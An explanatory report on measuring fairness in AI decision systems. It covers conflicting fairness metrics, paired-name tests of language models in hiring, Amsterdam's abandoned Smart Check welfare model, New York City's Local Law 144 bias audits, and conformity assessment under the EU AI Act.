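Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for technical jobs, and the ranking tool shortlists everyone above a certain score. To test it, experienced recruiters read every CV and judge 400 applicants from A and 100 from B suitable. The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the property the system is meant to predict, is 40% in A and 20% in B. In both groups, the tool shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones.

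| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 380/1,000 = 38% | 120/500 = 24% |
| True positive rate | suitable and selected ÷ suitable | 320/400 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unsuitable and selected ÷ unsuitable | 60/600 = 10% | 40/400 = 10% |
| Precision | suitable and selected ÷ selected | 320/380 = 84% | 80/120 = 67% |

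The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Researchers call equal selection rates *statistical parity* or *demographic parity*. The moral idea behind this measure is that groups should share opportunities in proportion to their numbers, often because past injustice may explain why one group looks less qualified. The tool fails this test because an applicant from A is more likely to be shortlisted.

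The best-known limit for such differences is the US *four-fifths rule*, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 24/38 = 0.63, well below 0.8. The rule is easy to apply but somewhat arbitrary. The tool rejects 62% of A and 76% of B, a ratio of 0.82, so the same decisions would pass if the firm compared rejection rates instead.

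The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the National Law Review, if a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the Guidelines require the employer to show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A low ratio therefore does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination.

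The four-fifths rule's official standing is now weak. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. On 8 December, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), one of the four agencies, voted 2-1 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Employers can still be liable under Title VII for practices with a disparate impact. The ratio is still used elsewhere, such as in New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools.

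*Equal error rates* require the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in each group. The moral idea is that an applicant's chances should depend on her suitability, not her group. The tool passes this test because a suitable applicant has an 80% chance in either group. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, compares only the true positive rates, on the view that the main injustice in hiring is overlooking someone who could do the job.

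*Equal precision*, or *predictive parity*, requires that the same share of selected people be suitable in each group. The moral idea is that a place on the shortlist should mean the same thing for everyone. The tool fails this test because about one in six shortlisted applicants from A is unsuitable, compared with one in three from B. Recruiters who notice this may start to distrust every shortlisted applicant from B, including the 80 who are suitable.

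### Why the measures conflict

A group's selection rate depends on its base rate p and the tool's two rates:

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

If the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, the difference in selection rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, which is the difference between 38% and 24%. The selection rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or if the tool selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, in which case the tool is useless.

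The conflict between equal precision and equal error rates is less obvious. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision. In a group of N applicants, pN are suitable, and the tool selects pN × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If a share PPV (the precision) of all selected applicants is suitable, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable people on the shortlist for every suitable one. Multiplying the two gives the number of unsuitable people selected. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N unsuitable applicants gives the false positive rate, FPR:

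FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the firm wants the same precision in B as in A, 84%, while still finding 80% of suitable applicants in each group. The identity then gives the share of unsuitable applicants who are shortlisted as 0.667 × 0.1875 × 0.8 = 10% in A and 0.25 × 0.1875 × 0.8 = 3.75% in B. An unsuitable applicant from A would be almost three times as likely to reach the shortlist as one from B.

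The firm would also need a more accurate tool to raise precision in B without excluding more suitable applicants. With the existing tool, it could raise precision by requiring a higher score from applicants in B, but this would exclude some suitable people too. It might then select 60 suitable and 11 unsuitable applicants from B, a precision of about 84%. Suitable applicants from B would have a 60% chance of being selected, compared with 80% for those from A.

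Equal selection rates are also hard to combine with the other measures. If the firm selected 38% of B, it would shortlist 190 people when only 100 are suitable, so precision could not exceed 53%. If it instead cut A's selection rate to 24%, it would shortlist 240 people, so at least 40% of A's 400 suitable applicants would miss out.

Chouldechova studied criminal justice, where the conflict had already caused a public dispute. COMPAS, a commercial tool, scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found that both claims were right. In data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants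 reoffended within two years. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants would be (0.51/0.49) ÷ (0.39/0.61) = 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders high-risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores, which Chouldechova summarises. A score is *calibrated* if, among people with the same score, the same share is suitable in each group. They showed that a calibrated score generally cannot also give both groups the same average score among suitable people and the same average score among unsuitable people. Because this conflict is in the scores themselves, changing the cut-off cannot remove it.

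Calibration does not guarantee equal precision either. Suppose the tool gives every shortlisted applicant either a 90% or a 60% probability of being suitable, and these probabilities are accurate for both groups. If half of A's shortlist and a quarter of B's score 90%, precision is 75% in A and 67.5% in B.

These results have two main exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the measures can all agree. If the tool predicts perfectly, error rates and precision are the same in every group, although selection rates still differ. Chouldechova's identity slightly widens the second exception, because a tool that never selects an unsuitable person has 100% precision and a false positive rate of zero in every group, even if it misses some suitable people.

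The conflict is also smaller when the base rates are closer together. If 180 of the 500 applicants from B were suitable (36%), the same tool would select 35% of B with a precision of 82%, close to A's 38% and 84%. Before accepting a provider's claim that a large gap was unavoidable, an assessor should therefore calculate how large the gaps have to be.

### When recorded suitability is itself biased

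All this assumes that the recruiters' judgement of suitability is correct. Firms often use past hiring decisions or managers' performance ratings instead, and these may contain the bias that the test is supposed to find. This problem is usually called *label bias*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) considers it alongside two others, which are having too few records from some groups and using proxies, innocent-looking data that stand in for group membership. A gap in a CV, for example, can be a proxy for having had children.

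Suppose 150 applicants from B are suitable, but the records wrongly mark 50 of them as unsuitable. The tool selects 80 of the 100 marked suitable and 10% of those marked unsuitable, including five of the 50 marked wrongly. It selects 85 of the 150 suitable applicants, or 57%. The firm would still measure 80% in its test, the same as for A, so the tool would appear to have equal error rates.

Even accurate records are incomplete. An employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, so it never finds out how many rejected applicants would have done it well. If managers used to demand more of women than of men, the few women they hired may be unusually capable, and their performance may be a poor guide to how well the women who apply now would do.

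Selection rates do not depend on suitability records, which is a strong reason to report them even if nobody expects them to be equal. For the other measures, the firm could ask several recruiters to judge a sample of CVs with names and other clues removed, then compare their judgements with the records. This would probably reduce the bias but not eliminate it, because the recruiters may share the old assumptions about what a good career looks like.

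### How an assessor can choose

The AI Act requires a search for biases but does not specify which of these measures to use. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) criticises it for giving no specific fairness metrics or methods. Punzi and colleagues note that in recruitment, the Act applies alongside labour and anti-discrimination law.

EU equality directives prohibit *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. For example, requiring welders to hold a welding certificate may exclude more women than men, but an employer can easily justify it. Requiring ten years of unbroken employment would be harder to justify.

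The directives do not set a numerical limit. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule requiring two years' employment before workers could claim unfair dismissal. At one point, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition. The court said this difference did not appear, on its face, large enough to indicate sex discrimination, but that a smaller difference could do so if it persisted over a long period. A provider therefore cannot assume that a ratio above 0.8 is safe in Europe.

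This legal test suggests how an assessor could use the measures together. Selection rates show whether one group is at a disadvantage. If the gap is large, such as 38% against 24%, the assessor has to find out which features of the tool cause it and whether the job requires them. Error rates help here, because a difference in true positive rates means that the tool overlooks suitable people from one group more often, which no job requirement explains. The assessor should also look for a tool or setting that would fill the jobs as well with a smaller gap, because it is hard to call the existing one necessary without checking for alternatives.

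The measure should also reflect who suffers from a mistake. In hiring, the applicant suffers most if the tool overlooks her, so the true positive rate deserves particular attention. False positives matter more in a system that flags welfare applications for investigation, like the one Amsterdam tried, because an innocent person may face suspicion or delay.

Setting a different cut-off for each group can equalise a measure, but a lower cut-off for women would treat individual applicants differently because of their sex, and EU law permits such preferences only within narrow limits. Removing a requirement that the job doesn't need is usually safer. It also improves the chances of men who don't meet that requirement.

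A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18283, may make the procedure more uniform. It sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether the bias comes from the data used to build or test a system or from the algorithm's design. Its drafters discussed it in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The German standards institute lists an English draft dated November 2026, so providers can start working with it, but the text is not final.

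According to ETUC, the draft covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, "in line with their specifications". If an employer specifies that applicants with unbroken careers should rank higher, the resulting disadvantage for mothers may follow from the specification and so fall outside the draft's scope, but equality law would still apply. An assessor should therefore examine the specification as well as the tool's departures from it.

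### Small groups give uncertain answers

Suppose a test includes 50 suitable people from a group, and the tool selects 40 of them. The measured true positive rate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 5.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 11 points, so the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere between 69% and 91%. If the tool also selected 80% of 400 suitable people from another group, the margin on the difference between the groups would be about 12 points, so the test could find no difference even if a fairly serious one existed.

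The firm would need about 250 suitable people from the small group to reduce that group's margin to five points. With a base rate of 20%, this means about 1,250 applicants from the group, far more than most employers receive in a year from, say, blind people. Assessors should also look at combinations of characteristics, where the margins are even wider. If half of the 50 suitable people are women, the margin for the women alone is 16 points.

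Selection rates are easier to estimate because they include every applicant, but the four-fifths rule can still give misleading results. If an employer selects ten of 50 applicants from one group and four of 25 from another, the selection rates are 20% and 16%, so the ratio is 0.8 and the tool just passes. If the employer selects one person fewer from the second group, the ratio falls to 0.6. An assessor should therefore report the numbers of people and the margin along with each ratio.

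Comparing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If the tool is fair and the firm tests ten independent differences at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The firm can demand stronger evidence for each comparison, but then it will miss more real differences. Pooling data from several employers is often better, as long as they use the same version of the tool for similar jobs.

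### Experiments with invented applicants

A firm can avoid the shortage of data by inventing applicants. In a *paired test*, it submits two CVs that are identical except for the names, which suggest different sexes or ethnic origins. The two applicants are equally suitable, so the base rates are equal and the measures no longer conflict. Any systematic difference in their results must come from the name.

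Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models in this way. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

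The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43. It gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it chose the applicant with the white name 953 times and the one with the Black name 443 times. An earlier field experiment with applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names.

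None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after Gao and colleagues corrected for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

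The evidence that bias depends on the model is strong, because all the models judged the same applicants. A firm could therefore reverse the direction of its tool's bias just by replacing the language model. The evidence for a change between model generations is weaker, since only one model dates from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training to make models behave well shifted them first towards favouring minority names and then towards neutrality. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, shows no clear gap on race or sex, which fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

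An assessor also needs to work out what the numbers mean for a particular tool. A gap of three percentage points passes the four-fifths rule if the selection rates are 80% and 77%, but fails if they are 10% and 7%. The models saw each job's title, employer, location and date, and judged applicants one at a time. The ranking tool compares applicants with a full job description and with one another, so a slight preference could decide who gets the last place in the top fifty.

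Comparing a model's scores for two names can also miss effects that both names share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included CVs without any name as a control. One model scored an underqualified applicant significantly lower if the CV had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white applicant. Another scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either a male or a female name than with none. An employer that removes names to prevent bias may therefore change the scores in other ways, and should test the tool on CVs in the form the tool will receive.

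A more basic limit of paired tests is that they detect only the effect of what the tester changes. A tool could ignore names and still rank women low because it penalises career breaks. The firm therefore also has to compare results across groups of real applicants, which for some groups requires sensitive data.

### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Article 4a of the AI Act permits organisations to use specially protected data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, to detect and correct bias. Since July 2026 the permission has extended beyond providers of high-risk systems. The firm does not need this permission to compare applicants by sex or age.

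The European Union justified the extension by arguing that deployers can also cause bias and that bias also occurs outside high-risk systems. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits and could keep certain groups from getting them. The extension applies only if the possible bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article emphasises feedback, where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This could happen if the firm retrains the ranking tool each year on the hires the tool helped to select.

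The newly covered organisations face the same conditions as providers of high-risk systems. Besides the need to try other data first, the ban on sharing and the duty to delete, there are three more:

- Technical limits prevent re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
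- The organisation's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data were not enough.

The firm should try other data first, so it should run paired tests with invented applicants before it asks real ones about their ethnic origin. It would have a better case for collecting health data to find out whether the tool ranks disabled people low, because disabilities affect careers and CVs in so many ways that the firm could hardly invent realistic examples of them all.

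The ban on sharing protects applicants but makes testing harder. The employer may know which applicants are disabled, while the firm has the expertise to analyse the tool. Read literally, the condition stops the employer from giving the firm that information under Article 4a. The employer could run the firm's test software itself and send back only totals for each group, provided the groups are large enough that the totals don't identify anyone.

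The main privacy objection is that data collected to protect people can also be used against them. A leaked list of applicants' illnesses or religions could do more harm than the bias it was meant to reveal, and an employer might be tempted to look at the list when hiring. The conditions on security, access and re-use address these dangers, but only if the organisation follows them. Extending the permission to systems outside the high-risk category also lets many more organisations hold such data, including some with little experience of protecting it.

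The permission rests on a "substantial public interest", so an organisation does not need each person's consent. This helps the test, because people who refuse may differ from those who agree, but it also gives people less control over their data. If the organisation instead guesses ethnic origin from names, it will misclassify some people and still create information about a protected characteristic.

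These objections are serious, but a ban on using the data would make some discrimination almost impossible to find. The case for Article 4a is strongest where a system makes important decisions and simpler tests have failed to settle whether it is biased, and much weaker for a tool that recommends songs. If the firm deletes the data after correcting the ranking tool's bias against disabled applicants and later changes the language model, it will need new data to check whether the bias has returned.

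## What happened when fairness assessments were carried out?

Amsterdam spent several years developing and testing a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, then abandoned it in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. New York City has required bias audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. Researchers who looked for these audits found few and could not tell how many employers should have published one.

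### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article from a joint investigation by several newsrooms. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

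The city had good reason to be careful. An algorithm had contributed to Dutch authorities wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that led the national government to resign in 2021.

Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from an applicant's characteristics, so staff can see which ones raised the score. The final version used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and likely proxies for them such as postal codes.

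The training data differed greatly from ordinary applications. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of its own tests, more than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could have learned the investigators' prejudices.

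### Which errors the city chose to equalise

The city judged fairness by the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the size of that group. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden and that groups should bear it equally. The measure is also practical, because testers need to investigate only the flagged applications. To calculate the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many of the unflagged ones were in order.

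Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

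The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data needed investigation, so the measures were bound to conflict.

Even if the model had fully met the city's measure by wrongly flagging 14% of each group, it would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. This large gap would have arisen because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation.

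### The first test and the correction

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

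The city also measured its own caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team gave some training records more weight than others. If 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality were labelled investigation-worthy, and 40 of 100 with a Western nationality, the team could count each of those 60 non-Western records as 50/60 = 0.83 of a record and each of the other 40 as 50/40 = 1.25. In the Western group, the 40 labelled records would count as 1.25 each and the other 60 as 0.83. Half of each group's weighted total would then be investigation-worthy, so the model could no longer learn from these records that one group needs more investigation than the other.

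After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. However, the city corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap widened. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

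Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. This is a little too strong, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

### The welfare recipients' objections

In late 2021, the team presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, before the first test revealed any bias, the council advised the city to stop the project. According to a project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory, objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, and found the use of personal data disproportionate.

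The team removed age and some other variables, and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. But changing the variables could not fully answer the objection about proportionality. The council put the fraud rate at about 3% of applications. At that rate, 48 of 1,600 applications would be fraudulent, and the city would also have to score 1,552 other people to find them. The city was looking for honest mistakes too, which makes the comparison less stark, but whether the search justified the intrusion was still a political question.

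The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte were more favourable, and all approved the project. The city also completed assessments of data protection, human rights and the use of AI, according to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check. The entry stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

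Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could still hide discrimination against, for example, women with a migration background. Elected councillors had little chance to raise such questions, because they only heard about the project in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model in spring and summer 2023, although accounts differ on the exact months. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. An enforcement officer first checked whether the flag was justified, a second officer investigated, and a third employee made the final decision on the benefit.

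The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The overview on openresearch.amsterdam is more positive. It says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This comparison is doubtful if the model had fully replaced the old method during the pilot, as Lighthouse Reports writes. But the Pulitzer Center article describes a human review of the same applications, so it is unclear how far the city could compare the two.

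"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result, depending on how often the model wrongly flagged men. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. That gap of 2.2 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could explain it. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the gap would be 6.6 points with a margin of error of less than 5, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

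Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. This would explain the extra investigations, which a higher cut-off could have reduced, but not why the errors shifted from one group to the other.

The journalists could not see individual records, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals for each group. This protected the applicants' privacy but meant the journalists had to trust the city's figures. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the corrected model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report.

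In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council supported the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

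### Did the assessment work?

On one reading, the assessment worked, because the city looked for bias, found it and stopped before the model became a permanent part of the welfare system. On another, the case shows that a correction made on past data may not carry over to new applicants. De Zwart goes further and objects to predicting people's behaviour in this way at all.

The first two readings are compatible, because they concern different parts of the assessment. The corrected model passed the tests on past data, the impact assessments and the expert reviews. Only the pilot stopped it, and by then its errors could lead to real investigations of applicants. The city had tested the first version on real applications without consequences for the applicants. It could have tested the corrected version on new applications in the same way, which might have revealed the reversal without harming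 anyone.

It is harder to say whether stopping made welfare decisions fairer. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to them was also a choice. His objection is reasonable, but it supports correcting the caseworkers' bias more than using a model that had shown no clear advantage over them.

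### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools before use and every year afterwards. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group rate to get the *impact ratio*, which is compared with 0.8 under the four-fifths rule. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

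This median can hide disparities at the top of the list, which matters most in a ranking tool. Suppose the tool scores 600 men and 400 women, and 312 men (52%) and 188 women (47%) score above the median. The impact ratio is a comfortable 0.90. But if recruiters read only the top fifty, and those are 40 men and ten women, they see 6.7% of the men and 2.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.38.

The required audit does not cover age or disability, and it does not establish whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

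The law sets no pass mark either. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.38 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

### What the 2024 study found

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not apply to employers such as shops and restaurants.

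Few of the published results looked bad, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but the published audits were probably not typical. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the study began, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

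Employers had a financial reason to withhold a bad result. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could be used as evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

### Why a missing audit may be lawful

An employer without a published audit has not necessarily broken the law. It might not use such a tool, or it might have decided that its tool is not covered. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

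Two employers could therefore buy the same ranking tool and have different duties. An employer that gives the rank more weight than anything else needs an audit, while one that gives the rank and the cover letter equal weight does not. Applicants cannot see these weights, and recruiters may not follow them. If recruiters read only the top fifty applications, the rank matters most, whatever the official weights are.

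Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others are violating the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The 18 audits among 391 employers therefore do not mean that the other 373 broke the law.

The researchers recommend that the law cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. This would cover some tools that hardly affect decisions, but an inspector could tell whether a tool produces a ranking much more easily than how much weight a recruiter gives it. They also propose a central collection of audits, so that job seekers would not have to search each employer's website.

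### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of Local Law 144 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication.

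The department relied mainly on complaints to find companies that, unlike these 32, had published nothing, and it received only two complaints in two years, according to the company blog *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The low number is weak evidence that employers complied, because applicants often cannot know that a tool ranked them and complaints may not reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never got there, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

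The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to go beyond a system based mainly on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement as a result. That seems likely for employers with poor published audits, but less likely for those that publish nothing. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

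New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study and a report on how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees.

### Lessons for other assessments

Amsterdam's experience supports testing a corrected system on new cases before anyone acts on its output, but one pilot cannot show how often corrections fail. Amsterdam was also unusually willing to look for bias and let outsiders check its work. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

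New York's experience is mostly evidence about the duty to audit. If an organisation can decide privately that the duty does not apply, the public will learn little from the published results about the tools in use. A simple remedy would be to make employers publish that decision and their reasons, so that an inspector or rejected applicant could challenge them.

Neither case shows whether fairness assessments reduce discrimination. To find out, researchers would have to compare decisions made using an assessed tool with decisions people make without it. Amsterdam measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions but could not make a reliable comparison during the pilot, and New York does not require employers to measure bias in their recruiters' decisions. A job seeker who sees that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 and asks for a human review instead cannot know whether the recruiter's ratio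 is better or worse.

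## How does conformity assessment under the EU AI Act work?

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before release. This assessment covers the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, including risk management under Article 9, so it also checks the risk assessment. For most uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

A conformity assessment ends with a yes or a no, unlike a risk assessment, which ends with an estimate and a judgement, such as "five lost interviews a year, which is too many". The software firm could assess the risks of its ranking tool very well and still fail the conformity assessment, for instance because the tool keeps no logs.

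The assessor sees the risk assessment mainly through documentation. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the technical documentation must describe the risk management system in detail and explain why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate. If the firm never thought of a hazard, the documentation will omit it, and the assessor will probably miss it too unless someone tests the AI system again.

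### How a system comes to count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of these uses. The ranking tool evaluates job applicants, which is a listed use.

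Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this annex if it meets two conditions. It must be such a product, like an app that detects skin cancer, or a safety component of one. The product law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which involves an independent body.

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, so a deployer can change the classification by changing that purpose. If an employer instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer has to arrange the conformity assessment. The European Union's 2026 amendment then requires the chatbot's original provider to give the employer information and assistance, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing,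 unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Chatbot companies have an obvious reason to put this restriction in their terms, and an employer that ignores it will have a provider's duties without the information to fulfil them.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on decisions. Article 6(3) names four conditions, and meeting one of them is enough:

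| Condition | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Software that sorts applications by vacancy |
| It improves the result of work that a person has already completed | A tool that corrects the grammar of an interview report |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | A tool that points out that a recruiter has become stricter since last year |
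| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | A tool that translates CVs |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job. The ranking tool does this, so the exemption does not apply to it.

The firm's file reader is harder to classify. If another company sold it as a separate product for turning CVs into text, that company could argue that it performs a narrow procedural task. But the reader would still drop the second page of some scans, and applicants would lose just as many interviews. The four conditions depend on the kind of task a system performs, not how often it fails, so a provider should consider the consequences of errors before relying on one of the conditions.

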